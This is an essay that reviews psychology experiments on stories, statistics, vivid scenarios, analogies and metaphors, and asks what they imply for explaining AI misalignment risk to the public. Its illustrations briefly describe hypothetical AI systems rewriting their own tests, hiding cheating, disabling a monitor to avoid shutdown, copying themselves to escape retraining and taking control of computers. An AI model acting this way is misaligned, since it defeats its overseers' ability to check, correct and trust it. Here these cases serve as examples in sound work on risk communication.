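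For films and broadcasts, Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The story's effect was larger by 0.23 on average, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. Fourteen comparisons are probably too few for a precise estimate. Stories had an effect of 0.24 compared with no message, so taking the 0.23 literally would imply, oddly, that plain messages have almost no effect. For beliefs alone, the difference was 0.01, again with a wide interval.

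The closest evidence on whether stories improve understanding is Doré and colleagues' result for knowledge, an effect of 0.48, which is larger than their results for attitudes, intentions or behaviour. But this figure combines trials that compared stories with plain information and trials that compared them with nothing. It also leaves out one study with a very different result. Including that study lowers the estimate to 0.20, and the true effect could be zero. Both figures also concern health facts, and learning from a soap opera that a test exists is easier than learning why training can give an AI system an unintended goal.

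### Thirty ways to write a message

The small advantage of stories is typical of choices about how to write a persuasive message. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review covers 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies tested 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story, use humour, ask rhetorical questions, state the conclusion outright or mention opposing arguments. For each choice, the review calculated the average difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of the message. The median of these averages was an *r* of about 0.10.

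That is a *d* of about 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the better version will be more persuaded than a random reader of the other about 56% of the time. This figure is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.14, which is 0.2 divided by √2. The division is needed because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than one person's score does.

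Even this small gain could matter when millions of people see a message, but a writer can't count on it, because the prediction interval for *r* runs from −0.16 to 0.37 for a typical choice.

Choosing a particular audience or medium generally did not make stories work reliably. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked 93 average effects under one specified condition, such as print, and 214 under two conditions at once. The medians were 0.07 and 0.06, and nearly all the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. Stories had a reliable average advantage under six single conditions, but in all six the prediction interval extended further below zero than the average was above it. In print, for example, the average was 0.055 and the lower limit was −0.127. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler conditions, or combinations of three or more, might give more consistent results.

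Only two choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero. One is a sales technique that confuses people with an odd phrase and then immediately gives them a reason to agree, which is poorly suited to explaining a risk. The other is giving more evidence rather than less. Its average *r* was 0.225, more than three times the figure for stories, and its prediction interval ran from 0.040 to 0.395. A story can also contain evidence. For example, someone writing about reward hacking could follow one coding assistant through a task and also report how often other systems cheat. But O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the benefits of such features add up.

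The review also explains why single experiments on stories often disagree. An experiment needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.10, but the median study had 161, which gives it only about a 25% chance. Most experiments also use only one example of each kind of message. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to studying the difference between men and women by testing one man and one woman. If a gripping story about a chatbot persuades people more than a dull factual page, the story form may not be the reason.

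### What people remember a day later

More than half of the studies in Rahmani and colleagues' review measured the effect only once, straight after the story. Someone who watches a film about AI may not have to form an opinion on an AI law until months later. If people remember stories better than plain information, stories might have an advantage by then that most experiments would not detect.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, told online participants about three imaginary products, including a restaurant, each with a set of reviews. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, and a good estimate improved their odds of winning $30. With no other information, the best guess was 50%. For one product, they then got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they got a story,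 which was one randomly chosen review with a few sentences about the experience behind it. In one story, a customer called Justin had stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third product, they got no further information. The 985 people in the final sample gave estimates immediately and again the next day.

At first, statistics moved the estimates 20.6 percentage points away from 50%, and stories moved them 18.3 points. A day later, the effect of the statistics had shrunk by 73%, to 5.6 points, and that of the stories by about a third, to 12.3 points. The 2024 journal version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* gives almost identical figures.

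People's first estimates were about right for both kinds of information. By the next day, one customer's story about a bad evening was affecting their judgement more than twice as much as a sample of reviews. A story that people remember longer than the numbers can therefore leave them with a less accurate view if it is less representative.

The gap seems to come from forgetting. The next day, 61% of participants remembered that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative. Only 27% remembered the same about a statistic, and 7% could give the numbers. Among people who remembered correctly, stories and statistics kept their effect about equally well.

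Further experiments suggest that the effect of statistics fades because people confuse them with other information. The gap between stories and statistics widened when participants tracked six products instead of three, and the effect of stories also faded faster when the stories resembled one another. When Graeber and colleagues asked people to imagine a typical review as they read a statistic, its effect lasted longer, although their first estimates did not change. A writer could try the same with AI, for instance by giving the rate at which models cheat on programming tasks with a description of one model rewriting its own test.

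This experiment used a one-day delay and imaginary products that nobody had an opinion about. It also compared stories with bare numbers. A plain explanation of how reward hacking arises has causes and consequences, like a story, so people might remember it better than "4 of 13". The difference from the X-Files result is unsurprising, because a randomly chosen review is evidence about the other reviews, while an episode about aliens is not evidence about the government.

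### False stories and corrections

If stories last, false ones may be hard to correct. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) describes research in which people read case studies suggesting that a person's attitude to risk predicts success as a firefighter. Participants kept believing in the connection even after the researchers revealed that they had made up the case studies, especially if the researchers had asked them to explain the connection.

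A common explanation is that people build a causal account of what they read. Telling them only that a claim is false removes part of that account without replacing it, and they may prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. Lee and Albarracín therefore recommend corrections that offer another explanation. Telling someone that AI systems don't hate people is unlikely to be enough, because it doesn't explain why a system would do harm. It would be better to explain how training can reward the wrong behaviour.

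Stories are a natural way to supply the missing explanation, and Lee and Albarracín list turning information into a narrative among the ways to change beliefs. Detailed corrections usually change beliefs, but the false information often continues to affect people's attitudes and intentions. Repeating a false claim to deny it can make the claim more familiar, although it rarely strengthens belief in it.

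False stories also seem to affect beliefs more than false numbers do after people learn that the information was irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in their beliefs after a false story, even though those beliefs were further from the correct answer. The effect appeared even among people who said the story had not influenced them. The false stories also led people to imagine the events more. Someone who illustrates misalignment with a gripping but misleading story therefore can't rely on a caveat at the end to undo its effect.

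### From health advice to a shared and unfamiliar risk

Health stories usually urge people to do something familiar, such as getting a vaccine or eating more fruit, and the character can show them how. Doré and colleagues found that entertaining health programmes raised people's confidence in their own ability to act by 0.40. An equivalent for misalignment is hard to think of, because no single viewer can make an AI system safe, and a character who writes to a legislator is a less obvious example to follow than one who books a cancer test.

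Even within health, the effect depended on the subject. It was 0.32 for preventing illness, 0.15 for detecting it and about zero for giving up a harmful habit. Doré and colleagues suggest that people become defensive when a topic threatens them, and that entertainment may seem out of place. AI catastrophe is threatening too, but it isn't a bad habit of the viewer's, so it's unclear which of these results applies best.

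Doré and colleagues left out one study as an outlier, a field experiment by Bekalu and colleagues on messages for public health emergencies. In it, the story informed and persuaded people less than the plain message did. Including this study cuts the overall effect of the programmes from 0.28 to 0.15, an effect that could be due to chance. The study may be more relevant to misalignment than most of those Doré and colleagues kept, because an emergency that threatens everyone and requires a collective response is closer to misalignment than a campaign for healthy eating is. One experiment can't settle whether the health average applies to AI, but this one is a reason not to assume that it does.

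Changing a belief about AI may also do less to change behaviour. Across many subjects, the average correlation between belief and behaviour is only 0.17, according to Lee and Albarracín. It is higher for beliefs about the consequences of an action (0.30) than for beliefs that something exists (0.12). They suggest this is because some beliefs lead more directly to a decision. Someone who thinks a vaccine has severe side effects will conclude that it is harmful and refuse it. Before acting, someone who learns that training can give AI systems unintended goals must also conclude that such systems could do serious harm, that a law would help, and that their own letter or vote would make a difference. Supporting the law in a survey requires fewer of these conclusions, so a story might raise policy support without leading to any action.

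Stories about prejudice may be an even poorer guide than stories about health. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other outcomes, though the evidence for the difference was weak. They connect this with how stories help people see another group's point of view. Taking the machine's point of view in a story about misalignment could make people imagine humanlike motives that it doesn't have. A writer can avoid this by making the engineers the main characters, as in the account of the goblins.

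People may also be more willing to watch stories, an advantage these experiments can't measure. In one study, viewers found a drama about cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than a factual film on the same subject. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may be influential mainly because they reach large and varied audiences. But none of the studies they reviewed compared a story with a plain message while letting people decide whether to watch.

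## Experiments on vivid examples and imagined scenarios

Stories about AI misalignment usually include a vivid example, such as a coding assistant that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. The example may affect people even without a story around it, because it gives them something to picture. Experiments on judgement show that picturing an event can change how likely people think it is, without necessarily making their estimate more accurate.

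### What comes easily to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic and tested it on 877 people. The heuristic generally works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but other factors also affect recall and can mislead people.

People can judge things to be more common when examples come to mind more easily. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "ing" thought of 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter thought of only 2.9, although every seven-letter "ing" word would have counted. Other students estimated how many such words they would find in four pages of a novel. The median estimates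 were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place, which can't both be right.

Ease of recall may also affect which AI failures people know about. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans using short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, based on reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as problems in how developers collect and use data. Failures in answers may come to mind more easily because users see them, whereas training is hidden from almost everyone. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people will also tend to overlook misalignment, which usually starts in training.

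### Imagining an event

Asking people to imagine an event can make it easier to bring to mind. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not affect their predictions of how many games the team would win.

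Carroll also asked some of the students to explain why the imagined event had happened. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it, although earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely by creating causal connections. The experiments were small and could have missed a modest difference. Still, they suggest that a film could convince viewers that an AI disaster is likely without teaching them what would cause it.

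Imagining an experience can also affect behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

In the disease experiment, first published in 1985, trying to imagine the disease made people think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture. People seem to treat the difficulty of imagining an event as a sign that it won't happen.

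This is a problem for anyone explaining AI misalignment. A warning that a very capable system might "somehow" escape human control gives people little to picture, so asking them to imagine it could make them less worried. Films have made a robot army much easier to picture, but that doesn't make it more probable. A communicator could instead describe something concrete and realistic, such as a system that copies itself to another company's servers before its developers can retrain it. Nobody appears to have tested whether the disease result holds for AI.

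A 2021 study of the COVID-19 pandemic by Sinclair and colleagues found that pairing facts with imagined consequences helped people perceive risk more accurately, according to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. The same approach would suit reward hacking, because researchers have measured how often models cheat on particular tests. It would be harder to use for an AI catastrophe, because experts have no agreed figure to pair with the scenario.

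### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but can only lower its probability. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
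- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five percent of participants judged the longer description more probable than the shorter one. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable. For any two events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They asked other students to rate the probability of each description separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read the phrase that way, and 82% still rated the longer description higher. When asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% of students chose the longer one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

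The fallacy also affects predictions about the future. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2%. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. They gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, but a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Each participant saw only one version, so people could not have interpreted the short one in contrast to the long one.

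Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might find by likelihood. They ranked murder higher when the description said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than when it gave no motive. Writers about AI often supply motives too. "The system disabled its monitor to avoid being shut down" may sound more likely than "the system disabled its monitor", although the second statement would also be true if the system had done it to save computing time.

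In this invented example, a writer describes an AI disaster in five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The percentage after each step is the chance that it and all the earlier steps happen.

1. A company hands most of its AI research over to an AI system (80%).
2. Its training rewards passing tests, and the system learns to cheat on them (64%).
3. The system learns to hide the cheating (51%).
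4. The company's safety checks fail to catch it (41%).
5. The company gives the system control of its main computers (33%).

If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. A reader who finds every step likely could easily believe that the whole story is likely. Each step also helps explain the next, so the story may become more convincing as the writer adds to it, even though a sixth step with the same 80% chance would reduce the total to 26%. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog post about these experiments, suggests counting how many details a favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

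Hearing a detailed scenario may make some people's estimates more accurate. The flood estimates were inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was wrong. People who gave 2.2% may have forgotten about earthquakes, and a reminder could have brought them closer to the truth. Similarly, someone who has never heard of reward hacking may underestimate the chance of an AI accident until a scenario shows how one could start. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probability. They also designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages above don't show how common the fallacy is in everyday life.

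People make the error much less often when asked about numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. This fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews a long dispute over this point, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that using frequencies can make many such biases disappear.

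A writer could therefore ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and estimate in how many an AI system escapes human control, and in how many it escapes after a company has handed its research over to the system. The second number can't be larger than the first, and readers may notice this more easily than they would with percentages. But the heart attack questions were about a group of real people, and the method may work less well for futures that nobody can count.

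### Why one unlikely story does not disprove the risk

The opposite error is to dismiss a general risk because one story about it is unlikely. If AI could cause a disaster in ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance, a sceptic could examine them one at a time and correctly call each improbable. But the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%, because the chance of none happening would be 0.97^10, or about 74%.

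This calculation assumes that the ten routes are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of another. Real routes to an AI disaster probably share causes, such as a company too rushed to test its systems. The total chance would be only 3% if the routes always happened together, and 30% if no two could ever happen together. Someone who lists many possible disasters will therefore overestimate the total unless they also consider how much the disasters overlap.

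People tend to overlook risks that could happen in many different ways. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI, because a gripping story of AI takeover and a company's account of how it will keep its systems safe both describe a series of likely steps. If a safety plan has five stages that must all succeed, and each has an 80% chance, the plan will fail about two times in three.

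A single scenario is a poor way to convey the risk of AI misalignment, which could arise in several ways. Viewers who remember one film may think they have refuted the risk once they find a hole in its plot. Several short stories with different causes would show that the risk doesn't depend on any one cause, though each story would be less vivid.

### One case or many

Research on whether vivid examples or statistics persuade people more has had mixed results. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, reviewed 61 papers and concluded that the answer depends on how emotionally involved people are. Anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the audience personally, and less when it was mild, did not concern health or affected other people.

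AI misalignment doesn't clearly belong to either group. The possible harm is severe, but it isn't a health issue, and many people don't expect it to affect them. Environmental risks may be a better comparison, since people share them too. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that narrative evidence significantly increased people's perception of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. This favours examples, at least for raising concern, but it doesn't show that the people who became more concerned also became better informed.

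Charities have long relied on the claim that people give more to help one identifiable victim than to help many anonymous ones. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is among the most cited sources for this "identifiable victim effect". Small and colleagues found that teaching people about this effect made them give less to the identifiable victim but no more to the anonymous ones.

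*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) explains that the comparison behind this finding was unfair because the two appeals differed in several other ways, any of which could have affected donations. The appeal about one victim told a story about a child, included a picture and described how the money would help. The appeal about many victims used bullet points, covered both adults and children, and had no picture or description of how donations would help.

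Hart and colleagues showed 924 Americans an appeal from an invented charity for poor single mothers. The appeal described either one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the statistics. Participants reported their feelings, said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, and rated three proposed laws. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, compared one identified person with statistics about many people while varying the picture. In both experiments, the researchers found no significant difference between the appeals about an individual and those about a group.

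A later attempt by Maier and colleagues (2024) to replicate the original finding also failed, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in responses, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3%. The effect may still exist in some settings, but a campaign about AI shouldn't count on it.

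The evidence doesn't clearly favour featuring one victim or many in a campaign for a new law. In earlier research that Hart and colleagues describe, people supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics on poverty than after reading a story about one poor person. They also supported climate policies more after reading about many polar bears than about one. A possible reason is that a story about an individual leads people to hold that individual responsible. For example, readers of an article about a man misled by a chatbot might blame him for trusting it and overlook the company that trained it. However, the 2018 experiments also measured policy support and did not reproduce the difference between one victim and many.

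### Stories about the reader's own life

A story can also make a risk vivid by making the reader the main character. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write about how a future event would affect their own lives. Participants first answer questions about themselves, and the program uses their answers to write an opening, forecast how the event would affect them and plan a plot. As they continue the story, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

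Two experiments tested the program, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. In the first, one group wrote for about six minutes about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and a second used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

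The main outcomes were policy attitudes and psychological closeness, meaning how much people felt the issue affected their own lives. The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
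| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellite security much more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because most people had not made up their minds about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. In the science experiment, the program shifted the attitudes of people who knew little about the issue by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the expert story, but hardly shifted the attitudes of people who knew more.

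The two experiments also measured attitudes differently, which makes them harder to compare. The science experiment used only two questions, one asking how much American science had benefited the participant. The satellite experiment used seven, covering the issue's importance, spending and willingness to vote against politicians who would cut the funding. The researchers found less evidence for other explanations of the gap, but they did not experimentally vary how settled people's opinions were.

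It is hard to predict which result would apply to AI misalignment. Few people know how training can give a system an unintended goal, so their views on this may be easy to change. But AI is now constantly in the news, and the polls described earlier show liberals and conservatives increasingly disagreeing about whether AI could end humanity, so attitudes to AI regulation may be starting to resemble attitudes to science funding.

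Participants' comments show some risks of this approach. Specific details made the story vivid but also gave people something to doubt. The 14-month wait was both the second most common reason for saying the science story worked and the second most common complaint. Some people found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable", although that experiment had the larger effect on attitudes. Two participants complained that the program had invented details about their lives, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died.

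A more serious problem for understanding is that the personal story can take the place of the explanation. Of those who described what hadn't worked in the science experiment, 12.8% said they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy issue. In the satellite experiment, 16.7% said the story showed the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. Similarly, someone who writes about losing their savings to a rogue AI system might become very worried without understanding why the system went wrong.

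The experiments did not test comprehension, and they measured attitudes only right after the writing. They also can't separate the effect of the personal details from the effects of writing the story oneself or of the choice of event. In the science experiment, for example, the expert story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the program's users wrote about delayed care. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their program could make a false risk feel as close as a real one.

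### Video or text

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested the common assumption that video is the most vivid and therefore the most persuasive way to present a risk. They studied 7,609 Americans using 72 short clips, including political advertisements and popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or receive neither.

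Video made people more confident than text did that the events in the message had really happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. Its advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11. Even the largest advantage in persuasion for any clip was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. Video was also barely better than text at making people want to learn about the subject.

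Belief here means only accepting that the event shown really happened. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for instance, participants said whether they believed he had actually said it, and separately whether they agreed with him. Footage of a real AI system cheating on a test might therefore help convince viewers that the incident took place, without changing their minds much about what to do. An acted scene of an AI takeover doesn't show a real event, so it may not have even this advantage.

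The true advantage of video could be smaller than these figures suggest, because a transcript is a dull way to present an argument in writing and a good article might do better. It could also be larger. Participants had to pass a test showing they had watched and listened to a sample clip, but people scrolling through social media can skip posts, and video may be better than text at making them stop.

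AI tools have made realistic video cheap to produce, and a newer experiment tested whether it has stronger effects than text. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effects on emotions and policy preferences, but its effects were no different from those of the long text and slightly weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions had stronger effects than the short text on every outcome except attentiveness.

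For someone with a small budget, a fuller written account with a few pictures therefore looks like a better investment than a video, although this experiment concerned foreign policy. If a writer fills the extra length with more plot, readers may find the scenario more convincing even though each new event makes it less probable. Explaining how the failure arises, or how often researchers have observed it, would use the space without adding more events that have to happen.

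## Experiments on analogies, metaphors and humanlike descriptions of AI

An analogy can explain in a few words how a failure arises, because it relies on an explanation the audience already has. It can also lead people to conclusions the writer never stated. Two well-known sets of experiments studied this, one on electricity and one on crime. A 2026 experiment tested the narrower worry that describing AI systems in human terms misleads the public.

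### How an analogy carries over an explanation

Gentner (1983) proposed a theory of how people interpret analogies in *Structure-Mapping*. Gentner and Gentner (1983) illustrate it in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* by comparing a hydrogen atom to the solar system. A reader first matches the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, then assumes that the relations between the sun and the planet also hold between the nucleus and the electron. The analogy doesn't imply that the nucleus shares the sun's own properties, such as being yellow and hot.

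The theory has two main rules. The first is that people carry over relations between objects but not the properties of single objects. A reader who compares an atom to the solar system assumes that a relation between the sun and a planet also holds between the nucleus and an electron. The second rule, "systematicity", is that a relation carries over more strongly when it belongs to a connected system, such as a chain of causes. For example, the sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets. People carry over "more massive" because mass helps determine which body circles the other, but they drop "hotter" because heat doesn't help explain the orbits.

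Conclusions drawn from an analogy are only guesses. The reader still has to check them against what is known about the unfamiliar thing, which is difficult for someone who knows nothing else about it.

Suppose a writer explains reward hacking with a parent who pays a child for a tidy bedroom floor, and the child pushes everything under the bed. The parent stands for the developer, the payment for the training score, and the floor for what the score measures. Readers ignore the child's age and height. But the child's motive is part of the causal story, so the second rule suggests that readers will carry it over too. They may conclude that the AI system knows what its developer wanted, and that scolding it would help. The writer said neither. Some systems could know what their developers wanted, but a story about a child is not evidence that they do.

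### Electricity as water or as a crowd

People who say that electricity "flows" may be reasoning about water, or they may just be using a convenient word. To find out which, Gentner and Gentner looked for problems on which different analogies should produce different mistakes. They chose simple circuits, in which a battery drives the current and a resistor restricts it, and asked what happens to the current when someone adds a second battery or resistor, either in line with the first ("in series") or alongside it ("in parallel").

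| Added part | Effect on the current | Picturing water | Picturing a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Doubles | One tank on top of another gives twice the height and pressure | No clear picture |
| Battery in parallel | Stays the same | Two tanks side by side give the same height and pressure | No clear picture |
| Resistor in series | Halves | A second narrow pipe reduces the flow | A second gate further on slows the crowd |
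| Resistor in parallel | Doubles | A second obstacle seems, wrongly, to reduce the flow | A second gate alongside lets twice as many people through |

People who picture water should therefore do better with batteries, and people who picture a crowd should do better with resistors.

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics answered the problems and then said how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured a flowing fluid and also understood how water tanks behave, while eight had consistently pictured moving objects. The results matched the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Gentner and Gentner call the pattern statistically significant, but their test statistic is 4.53, and with 15 people it would have to reach about 4.67 to meet the usual 5% standard. The students also came with their own analogies, so those who pictured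 moving objects may have differed from the others in some other way.

One interview shows the effect more directly because the same person tried both analogies. The participant first used the water analogy and wrongly predicted that two resistors in parallel would reduce the current. The experimenter then suggested thinking of a crowd. The participant imagined an arena with two gates instead of one and worked out that twice as many people could get through.

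In their second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught each of 18 students one of three analogies for electric circuits: water driven by a pump, water from a reservoir, or a crowd of mice urged along a race course by a loudspeaker. The mouse analogy helped with parallel resistors, where 93% of that group's answers put the current at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups. This scoring is generous because it accepts "the same" when the current is actually higher. On a stricter measure, the figures were 71% for the mice, 50% for the pump and 40% for the reservoir, a difference that could be due to chance.

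The other prediction was that students who learned the reservoir analogy would do best with parallel batteries, but only 40% of their answers were right, compared with 64% in the mouse group. Gentner and Gentner also tested what the reservoir group knew about reservoirs, and only 35% of those answers were right. Later interviews suggested that many college-educated people think water leaves its source strongly and weakens along the pipe, which is the same mistake people make about electric current.

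An analogy can only convey what the audience already understands about the familiar thing. For example, comparing AI training to dog training will help a listener who knows that a dog can learn something its owner never meant to reward, but a listener who thinks trained dogs simply obey may conclude that trained AI systems do too. A writer can avoid this by stating the relevant similarity, which here is that an AI system, like a dog, can learn something its trainer never meant to reward.

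Gentner and Gentner also suspect that one page of teaching was too little to get everyone to adopt the new analogy, because people usually already have some picture of the subject. The same is probably true of AI, which the public already compares to tools, brains and search engines.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Circuit problems have right answers, but many questions about AI are about what society should do. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor can change people's answers to such a question. They first asked 28 people to imagine a real beast or a real virus attacking a city. Those who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading.

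In one experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city, and half that it was a virus "infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest suggested social reforms such as better education.

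Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most. The great majority chose the statistics, which can't explain the difference between the groups. Asking readers which part of an explanation changed their minds is therefore a poor way to find out.

In a further experiment, the reports differed by only one word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city, and 71% of the beast group suggested enforcement, compared with 54% of the virus group. The words had no effect on their own when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, with 64% and 65% suggesting enforcement. The position of the metaphor may also matter. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group wanted to investigate the police or the prisons before giving advice. When it came in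 the last sentence, it made no detectable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read after it.

A follow-up study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found that metaphors had an effect even when people chose from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce that result and could not. They added a third version that called crime simply a "problem", so they could tell which metaphor, if either, moved people. They also tried removing other metaphors from the report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". Across four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, the metaphor had no detectable effect. The first three had about 250 people each and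 could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, people's top two choices included an average of 1.05 enforcement policies after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem".

In the two experiments that asked about policies beforehand, reading the report seemed to make people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. However, the question before the report was about the country's ten largest cities and the one after it was about a single place where crime was surging, which may explain some of the shift.

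Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated this policy 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one. In the combined data, 34.0% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus".

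The reply's argument is partly valid, but it also shows how fragile the effect is. Under the old classification, the same combined data suggested that the virus metaphor made people favour enforcement, which is the opposite result. Neighbourhood watch accounted for most of the difference between the groups. People who read "beast" were, if anything, more likely to choose welfare programmes and jobs (24% against 18%), which doesn't fit the theory.

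Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran an experiment without the disputed policy, asking 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report the result as significant because more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. But slightly more than half would match by chance, because more people had read "beast" than "virus" and most people preferred patrols anyway.

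The original gap of 18 percentage points has therefore shrunk to about 8 at most, and it may be zero. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, the parties differed by 22 points, almost three times the metaphor's effect.

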